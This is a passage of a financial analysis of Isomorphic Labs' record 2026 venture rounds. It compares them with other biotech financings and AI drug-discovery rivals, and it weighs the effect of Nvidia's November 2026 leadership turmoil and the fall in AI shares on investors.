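| Isomorphic Labs, Series B | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Preclinical |
| Roivant Sciences | August 2017 | $1.1 billion | Drugs in human trials |
| Xaira Therapeutics | April 2024 | Over $1 billion | Newly launched |
| Galderma | June 2023 | $1 billion | Products on sale |

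The last three rows come from *Xaira launches with $1B+ for AI drug development* (Landenberger, 2024), which compared Xaira's launch with earlier rounds. That part of the table may be incomplete, but the top is more certain. *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (BioCentury, 2026) reported in May that only Altos had raised more in a single biotech venture round. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reported that Isomorphic's Series B and Series C are the two largest biotech financings of 2026, so no other company can have raised more than $2.1 billion between the two rounds. R&D World's headline was therefore right to call the Series C "biotech's biggest venture round".

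The order stays the same after adjusting for inflation. American prices have risen by roughly a fifth since January 2022, so Altos's $3 billion would be worth about $3.6 billion today. The sums may not be quite comparable, though. BioWorld described Altos's money as "committed funding", which investors can pay over several years, and nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much of the $5 billion the company has received.

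A stronger objection is that Isomorphic isn't an independent start-up. Buntz (2026) left it out of *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026* because Alphabet "still controls at least 75% of its shares and voting rights". He gave first place to Rakuten Medical, a cancer company that has raised $809 million in total.

Buntz gives the most specific public figure for Alphabet's stake. It may come from the British company register, which records control in bands, the highest being 75% or more. In that case, it may cover only the British operating company. If it applies to the whole business, Alphabet would still have owned at least 67.5% after a Series C that sold 10% of the company, all of it to outsiders. The more of the round Alphabet bought, the more the funding record reflects a rich parent's spending on its subsidiary.

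### What Altos and Xaira did with their money

Altos Labs works on partial reprogramming, which means briefly switching on certain genes so that an adult cell regains some youthful features without losing its identity. The company has hired a chief medical officer, Joan Mannick, to help turn the research into treatments. Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (May 2026) reported that Altos wanted a higher public profile. The site guessed that Altos was under some pressure to show results because another company, Life Biosciences, had started a human trial of partial reprogramming for optic nerve damage.

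Buntz could document $238 million of funding for Life Biosciences, less than a tenth of the $3 billion Altos launched with. Life Biosciences got to patients by choosing one narrow use, while Altos set out to understand cell rejuvenation in general. Having more money did not make Altos faster, though it may still produce the more important medicines.

Xaira, which uses AI to find and design drugs, has also spent its first years on basic tools. GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* reports that it has been building virtual cell models. These learn from experiments in which researchers alter genes in huge numbers of cells and measure each cell's response. Xaira wants to use the models to find targets, choose suitable patients and predict toxicity. Isomorphic's plans for "new biology" are much the same, and Xaira has about a two-year head start.

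### Where the year's money went

HedgeCo.Net's *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) says drug-discovery start-ups have raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026. It credits "figures cited by Quartz", which suggests that Quartz took the total from another source, but it doesn't name that source or say which companies were included. The total is best treated as a rough guide.

It is also unclear whether the $23.2 billion includes the Series C. If it includes both of Isomorphic's 2026 rounds, they make up 31% of the total. If it leaves out the Series C, adding that $5 billion raises the total to $28.2 billion, and Isomorphic's share is 25%.

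The trade publication BioPharma Dive has a narrower count with a clearer method, covering companies backed by any of 26 venture firms. Wu (2026), in *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment*, reports that at least 68 of these companies raised more than $9.1 billion between January and June, the most in any first half since 2022. About 76% of the money came in rounds of $100 million or more, and most of the companies already had drugs in testing.

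BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026) lists the biggest rounds of the same six months.

| Company | Month | Amount ($ million) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | May | 2,100 | Preclinical |
| NewLimit | June | 435 | Preclinical, trials planned for 2027 |
| Beeline Medicines | April, extended in June | 426 | Phase 2 |
| Parabilis Medicines | January | 305 | In human trials |
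| Corxel Pharmaceuticals | January | 287 | Phase 2 |

Isomorphic's Series B was larger than the other four combined, which totaled $1.45 billion. That total may be too high, because Corxel announced a package of "up to" $287 million and Buntz could document only $7.5 million of it.

Young companies have not shared in the boom. Mike Nelson, a partner at the law firm Cooley, told BioSpace that seed and Series A financings were heading for their lowest annual number since before the pandemic. Later-stage rounds, by contrast, raised $4.5 billion in the first quarter.

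NewLimit, a company working on ageing, relies heavily on its own AI model and has yet to test a drug in people. Axios' *Future of Health Care* gives NewLimit's valuation as $3.1 billion, about a sixteenth of the $50 billion reported for Isomorphic.

### What rivals have raised

Only four of the 50 companies in Buntz's ranking put AI at the centre of their pitch. Together they have raised $1.96 billion, or 13% of the list's total. Isomorphic has raised nearly four times as much as those four combined, and about half as much as all 50.

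The largest of the four is Earendil Labs, which reported $787 million of financing in March and already has antibodies or other biologics in trials. Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies, raised $400 million in July, its third round in under a year, bringing its total to about $630 million. Boltz, the organisation behind the open model Boltz-2, raised $110 million, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*.

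Isomorphic's Series C is about twelve times the size of Chai's, but the two companies differ much less in what they can offer customers. Buntz reports that Chai has deals with Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis. Lilly and Novartis were also Isomorphic's first two partners. According to GEN, Pfizer gets early access to Chai's newest antibody model and a separate version trained on Pfizer's own data. Drug companies can evidently buy from several AI suppliers at once, and a rival needs hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions, to compete for their business.

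The companies that make general-purpose AI models are a different kind of rival. Anthropic paid $400 million this year for Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up with about ten employees. Simon Barnett of the venture firm Dimension, which had invested in Coefficient, told GEN that companies selling platforms need a view on whether the leading AI laboratories might eventually absorb their technology. Isomorphic is better protected than most because its parent owns one of those laboratories, DeepMind. But DeepMind has its own biology projects, including Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that suggests new targets and new uses for existing drugs.

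### Technology money and biotech money

Ben Zercher, who follows biotech for PitchBook, thinks the sector's investors have split into two groups. He told BioSpace in May that over the previous two years investors had pushed AI drug companies to stop making promises about platforms and show progress with particular drugs. Isomorphic escaped this pressure because of Alphabet's backing and what he called the "DeepMind halo". Rounds like its Series B "give tech capital a place to go in biotech", he said, while everyone else concentrates on getting drugs to patients. He thought this was "probably a healthy split".

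Buntz's ranking largely supports him, since 40 of its 50 companies have a drug in trials or on the market. The biggest exception is NewLimit, whose backers include Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures and Kleiner Perkins, all better known for investing in technology than in medicine. The three venture firms that joined Isomorphic's Series C, Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, are also known mainly for backing technology companies.

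The two groups do overlap. Alphabet's venture arm GV, for instance, has also backed LifeMine Therapeutics, which is preparing a phase 2 trial in kidney transplant patients. Sharad Chandra Vinayak of the research firm DelveInsight told BioSpace that investors in general had preferred platforms to single-drug companies in early 2026. By Eluri's count in September, AI-enabled companies had raised half of the year's ten largest biopharma rounds. But "AI-enabled" is a loose label. Although Parabilis uses AI models to design drugs, it raised its money for a cancer drug already in trials.

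Zercher is probably right about who is paying for Isomorphic, but it is less clear that the split is healthy. Technology investors may wait longer for a first drug, but they are less likely to notice a weak target or a poorly designed animal study. Andrii Buvailo, an analyst quoted by GEN, offered two explanations for the Series B. Thrive and Alphabet might believe in the technology and want to buy before clinical results change the price, or valuations might no longer depend on clinical evidence at all. The same doubt applies to the Series C.

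Reliance on technology investors also ties Isomorphic to the market for AI companies, which had a very bad November.

### Nvidia and the fall in AI shares

Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chip company Nvidia and led it for decades, resigned on 12 November. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's abrupt departure shakes AI industry's foundations* (Hof, 2026) reported the next day that Nvidia was losing hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

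Nvidia's business was doing extremely well, with operating income of $63.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion in the latest quarter it had reported (Franzen, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*). Investors were more worried about its role in financing its own customers. Nvidia invests in AI companies or guarantees their borrowing, and those companies rent computing from data-centre operators that buy Nvidia's chips. If an AI company struggles, Nvidia loses both sales and money on its investment.

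Franzen cites an International Monetary Fund review of 14 such deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt. The companies receiving the money had promised $1.4 trillion of future purchases. A new chief executive at Nvidia might be less willing to continue these deals.

The first fall was fairly selective. Shares in Nvidia and some companies that depend on it fell, while shares in its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose. Investors seem to have expected Nvidia's customers to buy elsewhere, rather than demand for AI to collapse.

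Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a week after Huang's resignation. The company had sought more than $64 billion, nearly 13 times as much as Isomorphic's record round. Later in the month, Nvidia's shares rallied on reports of Huang's reinstatement and then lost nearly 6% in a day, according to The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* (2026). The worry in the headline was that a chip glut might leave manufacturers with chips they couldn't sell.

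Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, reported that Nvidia lost almost 8% on 4 December after news that it would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. American regulators were already investigating Nvidia's accounts. This time AMD and Broadcom fell too, by about 8% each, and CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%.

OpenAI had annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November and had expected nearly 20% more. It had also cut the target for its current private round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it wanted to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's shares rose 4% on the same day, so investors had not turned against every AI company.

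### Where Isomorphic gets its computing

Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines" when Nvidia had been without Huang for five days. Dina linked the remark to other AI companies' worries about the turmoil at Nvidia, so Hassabis most likely meant that Isomorphic can get the chips it needs whatever happens there. In another context, the phrase could mean that the company keeps its partners' data safe, which also matters to drug companies.

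He didn't explain why the supply is secure, and Isomorphic Labs has not named its supplier. The supplier is probably Google, and the supply may be secure because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom. Jumper and colleagues used TPUs to train AlphaFold 2. If Isomorphic runs IsoDDE on them, it depends much less on Nvidia than most AI companies do. Nvidia is also not among the investors that Isomorphic has named.

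Relying on Google would bring a different risk. Google needs the same chips for its own AI models and for cloud customers such as Anthropic. In a shortage, Alphabet would have to decide whether to put drug design ahead of a paying customer. Isomorphic's outside shareholders don't know whether a contract guarantees the company's share of the chips or whether that share depends on Alphabet's goodwill.

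Isomorphic sells drug designs and buys computing, so a chip glut that lowered the price of computing would do it no direct harm and would make its money go further. The lower price would hurt CoreWeave, which makes its money by renting out computing.

### Whether investors ignored the turmoil

Kristin Jensen of BioPharma Dive wrote on the day of the announcement that investors in Isomorphic "appear unfazed" by the AI industry's troubles. The timing makes this hard to establish, since Bloomberg had reported the talks on 8 October and the round's approximate size and price by 4 November, eight days before Huang resigned.

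Investors in a private round normally agree the price in a short document called a term sheet, then spend several weeks checking the company while lawyers write the contracts. They can usually withdraw until they sign those contracts. Isomorphic hasn't said when its investors signed. If they signed before 12 November, the round isn't evidence of how they reacted to Huang's departure. If they signed in the five days between his resignation and the announcement, they chose to go ahead, though a venture firm that backs out at the last moment also damages its reputation with other founders.

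Investors who settled on a price in early November already knew of some trouble and could have taken it into account. The New York Times had reported on Huang's relationship with the suspected spy on 29 October, and lenders had been asking for stronger guarantees on Nvidia-backed projects since at least the start of October. The investors could not have known that Huang would leave or that the December sell-off would follow.

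The size of the round does favour Jensen's reading. It came to $5 billion, the amount Bloomberg had reported before the resignation, so the turmoil doesn't seem to have reduced the investment much. However, the investors could have negotiated an unreported discount after 12 November.

Even investors who went ahead after the resignation may have had little reason to be alarmed. Venture funds collect commitments from their clients in advance and hold their investments for years, so they don't have to sell when share prices fall. Isomorphic's success also depends mainly on whether its drugs work, which a scandal at a chip company doesn't affect.

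The market for biotech shares was also much healthier than the market for AI shares. BioSpace counted 18 biotech IPOs in the first half of 2026, compared with eight in all of 2025. Parabilis raised $670 million when it listed in June, a record for the industry. Biotech companies could still go public in mid-November, when Eluri reported that Windward Bio, which develops drugs for lung and skin diseases, had raised $225 million in its IPO. Investors who saw Isomorphic as a drug company would have had more reason for optimism than those who saw it as an AI company.

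OpenAI's smaller target shows that private investors had become more cautious about at least one AI company by the start of December. It is a poor guide to Isomorphic's prospects, because OpenAI was seeking a valuation 25 times as high and had just missed a sales target, while Isomorphic has hardly any sales. A large round for another preclinical AI drug company, at a price agreed after 4 December, would be a better test. Isomorphic doesn't need to raise money soon, so a fall in AI valuations would hurt it mainly if it lasted until the company's next round.
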